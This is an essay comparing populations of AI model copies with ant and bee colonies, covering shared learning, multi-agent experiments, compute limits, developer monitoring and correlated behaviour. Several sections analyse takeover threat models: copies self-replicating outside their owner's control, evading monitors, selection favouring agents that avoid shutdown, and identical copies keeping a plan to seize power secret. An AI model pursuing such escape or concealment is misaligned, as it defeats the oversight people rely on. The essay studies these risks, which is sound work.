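Copies of the same model have identical weights, so sharing weights is useful only after learning has changed one copy's. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers this way of sharing knowledge a decisive advantage of digital minds over biological ones. When one model learns something, "all the others know it", he told a conference in 2023, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A person who understands quantum mechanics can't copy the relevant connections into someone else's brain and has to teach the subject slowly.

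Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says that thousands of identical agents can look at different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. In outline, this works as follows:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights, $w$.
2. Each copy receives different data.
3. Each copy, numbered $i$, calculates the small change $\Delta_i$ to the weights that would reduce its errors on its own data.
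4. The computers average the changes from all $n$ copies and add the result to the old weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

5. Every copy adopts the new weights, so the copies are identical again and can repeat the process with more data.

Suppose one weight is 0.50, and three copies would change it by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01. The average change is +0.01, so all three copies set the weight to 0.51. Each copy has now learned a little from data that only the others trained on. If the copies share their changes after every small step, the result is the same as if one model had trained on all the data, because the change that reduces the average error is the average of the individual changes.

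Ant colonies can't share learning this way. An ant that has learned a route can lead others along it or leave a trail, but she can't give them her memory. Hinton thinks the AI copies' method explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

### The limits of shared learning

Hinton's claim is true of training but misleading about copies at work. Once a company releases a model, the weights usually stay fixed, whatever the copies discover while they work. The company may later use records of that work to train a new version, but this takes time, and the company decides what to include. To pool their learning this way without the company, copies would need access to the weights and to computers suitable for training.

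A new version of a multi-agent system does not reach every running agent at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that an update could break agents in the middle of a task, so the company runs the old and new versions side by side and moves the work across gradually.

Until the model is retrained, copies can share what they learn through notes. This is much quicker than retraining, but the lessons do not become part of the model.

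Averaging also works less well if the copies have learned separately for a long time. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, and give the right answer whenever the two weights multiply to 1. One copy might learn the weights 1 and 1, and another −1 and −1. Both copies are correct, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged model outputs 0 for every input. Large models can fail in similar but less obvious ways. The risk is smaller when the copies have moved only slightly from the same starting point, as they do in ordinary training. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson also questioned whether anyone could easily merge minds that had adapted to different tasks.

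A rare lesson can also get lost. If only one copy in a thousand encounters a fact, averaging makes that fact's effect on the weights a thousand times smaller. A fact usually has to appear many times in training before the model can recall it reliably, whereas a single message could send it to all the copies at once.

### Patel's forecast of firms that merge their workers

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects future AI systems to overcome these limits. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company staffed entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He uses Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can learn about most of the company only through filtered reports. An AI chief executive, "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they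 learned from every customer, product and engineering decision.

Patel suggests that, instead of relying on simple averaging, the copies could return written summaries, share their internal states, or alter specific weights to store an insight. The firm would then have almost no miscommunication and could act on a single plan more fully than any human company can. Since companies exist partly because it is cheaper to organise work inside them than to buy it on the market, he expects such firms to grow much larger than today's. He doubts that one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a firm that grows too large may lose the feedback from profits and losses that shows whether its plans work.

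Patel points out that the AI managers would know everything about the firm, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. This makes the great power described in the forecast more worrying, because the shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the firm was still serving them. Whether it would stop serving them depends on the copies' goals.

Patel is only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. None of the techniques he mentions can yet merge the experience of a large workforce without loss. In a footnote, he suggests that AI systems may do better to keep communicating in separate tokens, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters. Crosscombe and Sato make a similar case for narrow channels in nature, citing studies of robot swarms that performed worse when researchers relaxed the limits on communication. Their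 argument is a proposal for further experiments, but it is a reason to doubt that the widest channel is always best.

### More communication and better coordination

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do). They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with up to four agents per team. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with, so each member could take fewer steps.

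The table shows the average change in performance compared with a single agent. In the independent teams, the agents did not communicate, and the system simply combined their answers. In the centralised teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it.

| Task | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +0.2% |
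| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Using a command line | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Even agents that never communicated achieved most of the gain. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, arranged the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

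Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. Communication helped in that most centralised teams beat the independent ones, but a single agent often beat both. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, the number of messages per turn did not reliably predict a system's performance. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These patterns are uncertain, since the statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation, and the agents ran on models that are now at least a year old.

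An operator with enough money can increase the budget. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends several others to search, did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test. Teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. In a related analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. The searching agents could not coordinate with one another, so the gain seems to have come mainly from more agents reading more pages. Early versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question, or let agents distract each other with constant updates.

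### Forty-five agents and a forum

In August 2026, Anthropic tested a more open form of cooperation by giving 45 agents a shared forum and asking them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The group ran on Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws. Agents that ran on the same model but worked independently found 21.

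The comparison was unequal. The group used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The researchers also told the independent agents to search only the core parts of each project, while the group could look anywhere and made about half of its discoveries outside the core. In the core, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found about 3, which Anthropic considers comparable. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

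The forum may still have helped. Agents in the group built their own tools, began to specialise in certain kinds of flaw, and could move to wherever the search was going well. The members' ability also mattered a lot, since a similar group running on the weaker Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. The task suited a large group because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

Mistakes matter more in software development. In another of the experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, so each could read everything the others had written. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace that didn't suit human players. The results were similarly poor whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from one agent acting as chief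 executive.

As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the game, especially with the older models. Eighty agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by each keeping to their own files, so they worked in parallel more than they collaborated. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

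An attempt to gain power over people would probably involve both kinds of work. Searching thousands of computer systems for weak points is easy to divide among copies, and a large population of them could be very good at it. Keeping a long plan consistent while people respond to it is more like building the game, because one agent's mistake or change of course can ruin the others' work. On this evidence, more copies and faster communication help more with the first kind of work than the second, although newer models are improving at both.

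### Groups that fail to share or check facts

The agents building games had a complicated task, so their failures might be weak evidence about how well agents communicate. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a much simpler task, choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts showed that the other option was better. The agents could discuss the choice before they voted.

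Each agent could have shared the facts only it had in a few sentences. An agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, but groups running on most of the models did so in only 17 to 36% of cases. This was worse than a coin toss because the facts available to every agent favored the wrong choice. Agents either never mentioned the facts only they had or gave in once the others seemed to agree. Human groups make the same mistake. Groups running on Mythos 5 did far better, at about 85%, so this weakness may not last.

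Agents can also be too willing to believe what other agents tell them. In another test, an agent used reports from four others to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take. One of the four sometimes lied, and the reports overlapped enough for a careful agent to notice. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

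Ants that check the food before adding to a scent trail are less likely to reinforce a false one. A copy of an AI model can accept a false report and pass it to thousands of others before any of them has checked it. That would make it easier for one deceitful copy to recruit the rest to a bid for power, but also easier for people to disrupt the bid with false messages.

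## How colonies and copies multiply

An agent that needs help with a plan can try to persuade copies already running, or it can start new ones if its software allows it. A worker ant can only raise the eggs she finds in the nest, and nearly all of them come from the queen. The queen therefore limits how fast a colony can grow. She also reduces conflict among workers over who reproduces. Copies of a model have no queen, but they need computers, and their owners decide what runs on those computers.

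### How a queen limits growth

In one species of leaf-cutting ant, a queen can lay more than 100 eggs a day and workers live for only a few months, according to *Oviposition, Life Cycle, and Longevity of the Leaf-Cutting Ant Acromyrmex rugosus rugosus*. These two facts put a ceiling on the size of a colony with one queen. If she lays $e$ eggs a day and each worker lives for $L$ days, deaths catch up with births when the number of workers reaches

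$$N_{\max} = eL.$$

If one queen lays 100 eggs a day and workers live 120 days, the colony can have at most 12,000 workers, even if every egg survives. Fire ant colonies have 80,000 to 400,000 members, according to *Therapeutic Potential of Solenopsis invicta Venom*, so they must have queens that lay more eggs, more than one queen, or workers that live longer.

The workers in turn limit how many eggs the queen lays. *The Seasonal Natural History of the Ant, Dolichoderus mariae, in Northern Florida* describes an experiment in which researchers kept some queens alone and others with 5 or 30 workers. On the first day, queens in every group laid about 33 eggs each. On the second day, the solitary queens averaged one egg, those with 5 workers averaged 8, and those with 30 workers averaged about 22. By the fourth day all had stopped, which suggests that even 30 workers are too few to keep a queen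 laying.

A new colony is vulnerable because its queen has no workers. Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler describe how a young harvester ant queen mates, sheds her wings, digs a hole and raises a first small batch of workers, using either her own fat or food she collects. Many queens probably die at this stage. Drought is one danger in the desert. Johnson found that lone queens survived better and raised more young when they had more water (*Desiccation limits recruitment in the pleometrotic desert seed‐harvester ant Veromessor pergandei*, 2020). A harvester ant colony that survives needs a few more years before it produces young queens and males. It may then live for decades, since the oldest known queens of two harvester species lived for 42 and 37 years.

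Fire ant colonies mature faster, in six to eight months according to *Pest categorisation of Solenopsis invicta*, and then produce thousands of winged adults a year. In a population of stable size, each colony leaves one successor on average, so nearly all of these adults must fail. If half of 5,000 winged adults are female and a colony produces only one such batch in its life, one young queen in 2,500 succeeds. If it produces a batch every year for several years, each queen's odds are worse.

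### How a queen limits conflict

Since workers pass on their genes mainly through the queen's brood, they have little to gain from neglecting it. Starting each colony from one queen also protects against selfishness. If a mutation makes all of a queen's daughters develop into queens, a colony she founds alone will have no workers, so it will die, along with the mutation.

The same mutation could do well in a colony with thousands of queens, because other queens' workers would feed the mutant's daughters. The biologist Jes Søe Pedersen gives a similar example in ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution*. One queen that laid only queen eggs could soon have several thousand descendants like herself. If they did the same, the mutation would take over, and eventually no workers would be left to run the colony.

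### Ants with many queens

Some ants live with this risk in nests that contain several queens, and sometimes thousands, as Helanterä explains in Myrmecological News Blog's *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies*. New nests form by budding, in which queens leave on foot with a group of workers and settle nearby. This avoids much of the danger of founding a colony alone. *Dispersal strategies in the highly polygynous ant Crematogaster (Orthocrema) pygmaea Forel* reports an experiment with mature queens from a species that has many queens per nest. Without workers, none of their eggs hatched and all the queens died within three months. With workers, only 2% of the queens died in the first month and 19% within four months, and they survived about as well with ten workers as with 400.

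When neighbouring nests keep exchanging ants and do not fight, they form a supercolony. The largest belong to the Argentine ant, which people accidentally carried from South America to other continents. According to Moffett (2019), one supercolony spans 6,000 km in Europe, 2,800 km in Australia and 1,000 km in California, where it may contain a trillion ants.

Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, tested how far this peace extends. They collected ants from 33 places along the coasts of southern Europe, paired workers from different places, and watched each pair for ten minutes. The ants nearly always either fought fiercely or showed no hostility. On this basis, the ants from 30 of the places belonged to one supercolony, and those from the other three, in eastern Spain, belonged to another. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even if they came from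 opposite ends of its range. At least one ant died in 98% of the trials that paired workers from different supercolonies.

The two supercolonies were still hostile to each other after 18 months in the laboratory, when every worker tested had grown up there on the same food. Giraud and colleagues therefore concluded that the ants recognise each other mainly by inherited cues. The ants do not seem to respond to overall genetic similarity, since those within the main supercolony differed considerably in their genes and still did not fight. The average relatedness of nestmates was effectively zero.

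Argentine ants seem to benefit from this peace. Nests that don't defend a border against their neighbours can put more into raising workers, and the extra workers displace other ants. Five of the 17 land invertebrates on a list of the world's worst invaders were ants known or thought to form supercolonies (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006, *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*).

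Having many queens does not by itself explain the enormous growth of invasive Argentine ant colonies. Pedersen and colleagues found that Argentine ants in their native range also live in supercolonies of unrelated ants with very many queens, but these supercolonies are only 25 to 500 metres across. The invaders also needed people to carry them to new places with favourable conditions. *Divide and conquer* reports that most invasive colonies of the dark rover ant have just one queen, so ants can spread without having many.

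Biologists also doubt that huge supercolonies can last. Helanterä and colleagues (2009), in *Unicolonial ants*, call them "an evolutionary dead end" despite their short-term success. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping only among relatives, but in a large enough supercolony workers help ants that are no more closely related to them than any others. Mutations that make workers worse at their job can then accumulate. Species that form supercolonies are also scattered among the tips of the ant family tree, as they would be if they usually died out before producing many new species.

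Selfish mutations add to the danger. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these mutations don't spread far in Argentina, because a small supercolony ruined by one will lose its land to a healthier neighbour. A supercolony that covers most of a coast has few neighbours that could replace it.

None of this has to happen soon. *Pathogen evasion of social immunity* used ants collected in 2022 from the main European supercolony, which had therefore lasted at least twenty years after the study by Giraud and colleagues. Twenty years is very little time in evolution, so the supercolony's survival hardly tests the prediction.

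Copies of a model can multiply much faster than Argentine ants. They also do not decay in the same way, because a fault that develops in one copy's context does not normally pass to the next.

### How many copies can run at once

Starting another copy takes little time once the weights are loaded on suitable chips. The main physical limit is how many calculations the chips can do, and a standard approximation gives the number of copies this allows.

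Let $N$ be the number of weights in a model and $D$ the number of tokens in its training data. To process one token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. In training, the computers must also work out how to change each weight, which takes about $4N$ more. Training therefore costs about $6ND$ operations in total, while running the model costs about $2N$ for each token. If the company used the same computers to run the model for as long as they took to train it, they could generate

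$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs proportionately more to run as well as to train. If training took $T$ seconds and each copy writes $s$ tokens a second, the number of copies that can run at once is

$$\frac{3D}{Ts}.$$

Suppose that a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds, so the result is

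$$\frac{45 \times 10^{12}}{7.78 \times 10^{6} \times 50} \approx 116{,}000.$$

A company that has just finished training a model could run more than 100,000 copies of it almost immediately on the chips it already has. A fire ant colony has a similar population but takes months to reach it.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that chips run the model as efficiently as they train it, but they are often less efficient at running it because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If running the model were a third as efficient as training it, there would be about 39,000 copies. Agents also use computing power for each new token they read in instructions, files and web pages. But an agent waiting for a program to finish uses hardly any, so the number of agents open at once can exceed the estimate.

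The number of copies also matters less than the number of ants in a colony does. An operator could run twice as many copies at half the speed, but they would write no more text in total. The operator might prefer a few fast copies for a plan in which each step depends on the last, and many slower ones for searching a large number of files.

Actual numbers are now of this order of magnitude. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000. We can't use this figure to check the estimate directly, because it covers only one platform and excludes Anthropic's customers, and the agents may not all have been writing at full speed or running on the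 same model.

### Electricity, money and permission

Chips also need electricity, and someone has to pay for both. Suppose the model has 400 billion weights and each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Each token takes $8 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so one chip can generate 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies. The 116,000 copies would need about 11,600 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the whole population uses about 16 megawatts, or 140 watts per copy. If a chip costs two dollars an hour to rent, each copy costs 20 cents an hour.

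That is very cheap for a copy that can do skilled work, but the whole population would cost about $200 million a year. To run without an owner's support, a group of copies would have to earn or steal that much, or run fewer copies.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that computing power will be the only real limit on how many expert workers a company can have. But he also expects companies to spend a lot of it on a few important jobs. He suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, which could use it to simulate the results of different strategies. If he is right, owners would not always use extra chips to run more copies.

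Chips are also scarce at present. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Sevilla found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Running more copies for one purpose may therefore leave fewer for another, or raise the price for everyone.

A copy also needs someone's permission to run, unless it can get around the controls. If a company keeps a model's weights private, customers can ask for more copies, but the company can limit their accounts or refuse them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run copies, and the company can't recall them. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. So a company may be the only one able to copy its closed model, but others may soon be able to run copies of a similar one.

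### The developer in the queen's place

Like a queen, a developer produces the new members of the population, at least while it is the only one with the weights. The copies do the work and do not make new copies.

But a developer has far more control than a queen does. A queen lays eggs but does not decide how many the colony needs or which workers should die. A developer can start copies for a particular job, watch what they do, and stop them when the job is over. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action on the company's internal platform before the agent carries it out. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person.

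In ant colonies, the workers do much of the policing themselves. A company's monitor can look for harm to people, whereas ants only stop behaviour that harms the colony or their relatives' reproduction. But people see very few of the transcripts, so they depend on automatic systems to choose the right ones.

The copies have also begun to help with something like rearing the next generation. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, by the company's own measure, but was not fully autonomous in any area measured. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The article also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who writes that METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most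 important contributions to training by itself. The developer therefore still has an essential part in producing new models, as well as the legal right to decide.

If that changed, a copy that chose training data or wrote the tests could make the next model more inclined to seek power, deliberately or by mistake.

For now, the speed of copying is less alarming because the developer controls the computers the copies run on. If a population grows by 100,000 in a day, the developer can remove that many just as quickly by turning off computers. Nobody can do this to the Argentine ants, because their nests are scattered along thousands of kilometres of coast and they find their own food. Copies could become harder to stop if they controlled their own computers in many places.

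### Whether copies could copy themselves

An agent with a long task might have reasons to make copies of itself without being asked. The copies could work on different parts of the task at once, and some could continue if people shut down the original. To run copies outside its owner's control, the agent would have to obtain its weights, find suitable computers, get the model running and keep paying for the computers, without people noticing in time to stop it.

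The first copy in a new place requires the most additional hardware. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold the weights. Once the weights are loaded, the same chips can run many copies. This is a little like a young queen, who has to raise her first workers alone but can increase her family quickly after that. An agent may be able to reduce the memory needed by compressing the weights or using a smaller model, though the new copies would probably be less capable.

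The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has studied many of these skills separately. In 2025 it reported rapid improvement. The best models could complete many simplified tasks, such as renting computers from a cloud provider or copying weights past weak security, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute cautioned that success in these tests did not mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions, where defences are stronger and an agent has to complete all the steps in sequence.

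Models have become considerably more capable since then, so a failure in 2025 is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But passing each test separately would not prove that a model could carry out the whole plan, because a plan with many stages can fail even if each stage usually succeeds.

### When copies would begin to evolve

Evolution by natural selection requires that offspring inherit variation and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Ordinary copies of a model don't meet these conditions, because the operator starts each new copy from the saved weights, so it doesn't inherit any differences that arose between earlier copies.

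The conditions could be met without any change to the weights. If agents are allowed to start other agents and give them notes about how to work, some of the notes will differ. If a note leads an agent to start more agents, and the agent passes the same note to each of them, the note will become more common. Copies with modified weights could evolve in the same way if agents saved the modified weights and started new copies from them.

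Even a small advantage can matter if there are many generations. Let $x_t$ be the ratio of agents with a new note to agents with the old one after $t$ generations, and let the new note produce a fraction $a$ more agents in each generation. Then

$$x_t = x_0(1+a)^t.$$

If one agent in a million has the new note at first and the note's advantage is 10%, the two notes become equally common after about 145 generations. Fire ant colonies need at least six months to mature, so 145 generations would take them more than 70 years. Agents that started new agents every hour would take about six days.

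That calculation assumes that the agents pass the note on accurately. If each agent rewrote it freely, the useful part might be lost before it could spread. An operator can also delete the notes and restart the agents from the original weights and instructions. This removes harmful variants much as starting each colony from one queen does, an advantage that a huge supercolony has largely lost.

If nobody did this, the population might come to include something like Pedersen's mutant queen, a type of agent that neglects its task and instead starts more agents of its own type. It could spread without wanting power or anything else. But if agents depended on limited chips, selection would favour those that obtained more chips and avoided being shut down. Giving copies control over their own copying could therefore affect their inclination to seek power as well as their capacity to do so.

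Whole companies might evolve too. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies vary and compete but can't reproduce, because the people in them are hard to copy. Patel thinks that a company staffed by AI could copy a successful team, or the entire organisation, with its skills and working habits intact. Competition would then select among much more accurate copies.

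Which of these companies multiplied would depend on profit, so customers would have some influence over the result, as would governments that taxed or fined companies for doing harm. A company that put all its profits into more copies of itself could still come to own a large share of the world's chips, even if none of the copies had been trained to want chips.

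## The costs and uses of being identical

In the forecast, Patel treats accurate copying as an advantage. Honeybee colonies, however, seem to benefit from variety among their workers. A young queen takes the risk of flying out of the hive to mate with many males, which makes her workers less alike. If colonies gain enough from this variety to justify the risk, a population of identical copies may be missing something useful.

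### What variety does for a honeybee colony

A honeybee queen mates with 6 to 20 males on average (Mattila and Seeley, 2007, *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success*). Kinship alone would seem to favor a single mate, since workers with fifteen fathers between them have an average relatedness of only about 0.28, compared with 0.75 for workers with one.

To find out what the colony gets in return, Mattila and Seeley artificially inseminated 21 queens, some with sperm from one male and the others with sperm from fifteen. In early June they put each queen in an empty hive with almost 8,000 of her worker daughters (Yong 2009, *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge*). Within two weeks, the colonies with fifteen fathers had built 30% more comb than those with one (Yong gives 20%) and stored 39% more food. They also foraged 27 to 78% more, although both kinds of colony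 had started with similar numbers of workers. By the end of the summer, they had five times as many bees and had reared eight times as many males.

A cold spell in late August killed about half of the single-father colonies, and the rest had starved by December. About a quarter of the varied colonies survived the winter, which can only have been a handful of hives. Their survival rate was close to normal for the area around Ithaca, New York, where about one in five new colonies survives its first winter. The experiment is therefore better evidence that losing variety harms a colony than that extra variety helps.

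Some evidence suggests that extra variety helps too. *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency* (Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues, 2015) compared colonies whose queens were inseminated with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers raised more brood per bee, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic mites. *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* tested the black garden ant, whose colonies are normally less varied. Small groups of workers from three colonies produced more larvae than groups from a single colony, though not more eggs.

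Genetic variety helps honeybees partly by making their responses more gradual. Workers fan their wings to cool the nest when it gets too hot, and their genes affect the temperature at which they start. If 1,000 workers all started fanning at 35°C, a rise from 34.9°C to 35.1°C would increase the number fanning from zero to 1,000, which might cool the nest too much. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 33°C and 37°C, the same rise would increase the number only from 475 to 525. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) found that colonies with several fathers tended to keep their brood at a steadier temperature than colonies with one, partly because their workers had more varied thresholds.

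Genetic diversity also protects colonies against disease. Tarpy and Seeley (2006), in *Intracolony genetic diversity significantly affects the incidence of American foulbrood disease*, inseminated queens with sperm from one or ten males and later infected their colonies with a bacterium that kills honeybee larvae. By the end of the summer, the colonies with ten fathers were stronger and had markedly less disease on average. The published paper, *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies*, treats this as support for the idea that queens evolved to mate with many males because doing so counters disease. Diversity probably helps because some fathers pass on more resistance than others, so an infection that spreads easily among one male's daughters spreads less easily among another's.

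### Division of labour among clones

Even clones can divide up a job such as defending the nest, as the title of *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* indicates. Biologists have often suggested that colonies need variety to divide their work, and the paper notes that division of labour often increases when members differ more in age, genes or body form.

Clonal raider ants are useful for studying this because they are almost genetically identical, have no queen and hatch in batches, so many are the same age. A few per cent are slightly larger and have more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries. Researchers can assemble colonies with whatever mix of genes, ages and body sizes they want to test. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* used such colonies to check mathematical models against the tracked movements of real ants. It concluded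 that differences in threshold, like those among fanning honeybees, cannot by themselves explain how insects divide their work. Experience and position in the nest, which can vary without any difference in genes, may also matter.

Clonal raider ants also do some things in unison. *Clonal raider ant brain transcriptomics identifies candidate molecular mechanisms* describes a cycle of about 18 days of egg-laying followed by about 16 days of foraging and nursing. Newly hatched larvae give off cues that suppress the adults' ovaries, and the adults start laying again when the larvae pupate. Almost identical workers thus take on different tasks when their circumstances differ, and change together when they all receive the same signal.

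Identical simulated agents can also fall into different roles, but a group with more varied behaviour does not always perform better. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, evolved a neural network with 82 weights to find scent alone. They then put 1,024 agents with the same network into one space, where each left a scent that the others could follow. After 100 generations of evolution, some agents stayed in small areas while others roamed widely, although no agent had met another during training. The differences seem to have come mainly from what each agent sensed around it. But the group collected the most scent at about generation 500, when nearly all its members sat still in clusters.

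### Copies that make the same choice

When two copies of a language model have nearly the same context and tools, randomness in their choice of words often makes little difference to what they do.

Anthropic found by accident, in an early version of its game-building experiment, that copies of a model often make the same choices. Thirty agents started at the same time, and each had to name its branch, a separate version of the code to work on. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that could translate its own code. The agents could talk to one another, but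 those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

These coincidences are harmless, but identical behavior can cause problems when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote small programs that asked for a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The agents all reacted in the same way, like bees that all start fanning their hive at the same temperature. Asking again is sensible for one agent, but it is useless if every agent does it.

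Copies also acted alike in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version of this game, two players each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other does. But two players certain to make the same choice can only both earn 3 or both earn 1, so they have a good reason to cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk before they chose, and they all settled on the same strategy, but they defected at the same time and earned far less than they could have. Acting alike removed the risk that one would exploit another, but it did not make them cooperate.

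### Similar answers from different models

A population could avoid some of this by using several companies' models, if those models differ enough. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 models on 100 requests that have no single right answer. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that they could measure the similarity of two answers, $a$ and $b$, by

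$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and usually near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about wealth and success.

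Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, though they describe this as only a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They sorted the ideas both with a language model and by looking for clusters in the numbers.

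| Answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A similarity of 0.8 can therefore mean much less than it seems to, but it is still two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas. (The figures for all pairs come from a method of choosing words intended to increase variety. The ordinary method gave figures at least as high.)

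The critics do not claim that models are varied. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In an older set of answers from 43 models, the share was 90.2%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, then left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

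The results suggest that five models from five companies may provide less variety than five independent minds would, though similar metaphors don't prove that the models have the same weaknesses. Someone who uses one company's model to monitor another's should test whether both miss the same things.

### Shared errors, attacks and corrections

Sameness reduces what a population of copies can achieve by trying repeatedly. Take again the ten-stage plan in which one copy has a 50% chance at each stage. Five copies that fail independently have about a 73% chance of completing it. Now suppose that at each stage there is a 50% chance of a problem on which the copies all succeed or all fail together. The chance that at least one copy gets through a stage falls to

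$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.97 \approx 0.73,$$

and the chance of completing all ten stages falls to about 5%. A large population can therefore be much less capable than its size suggests if its members keep making the same mistake.

The same correlation can help copies keep a secret. If 300 copies know of a plan to seize power and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them reports it is about 5% if they decide independently, but 99% if they all make the same choice.

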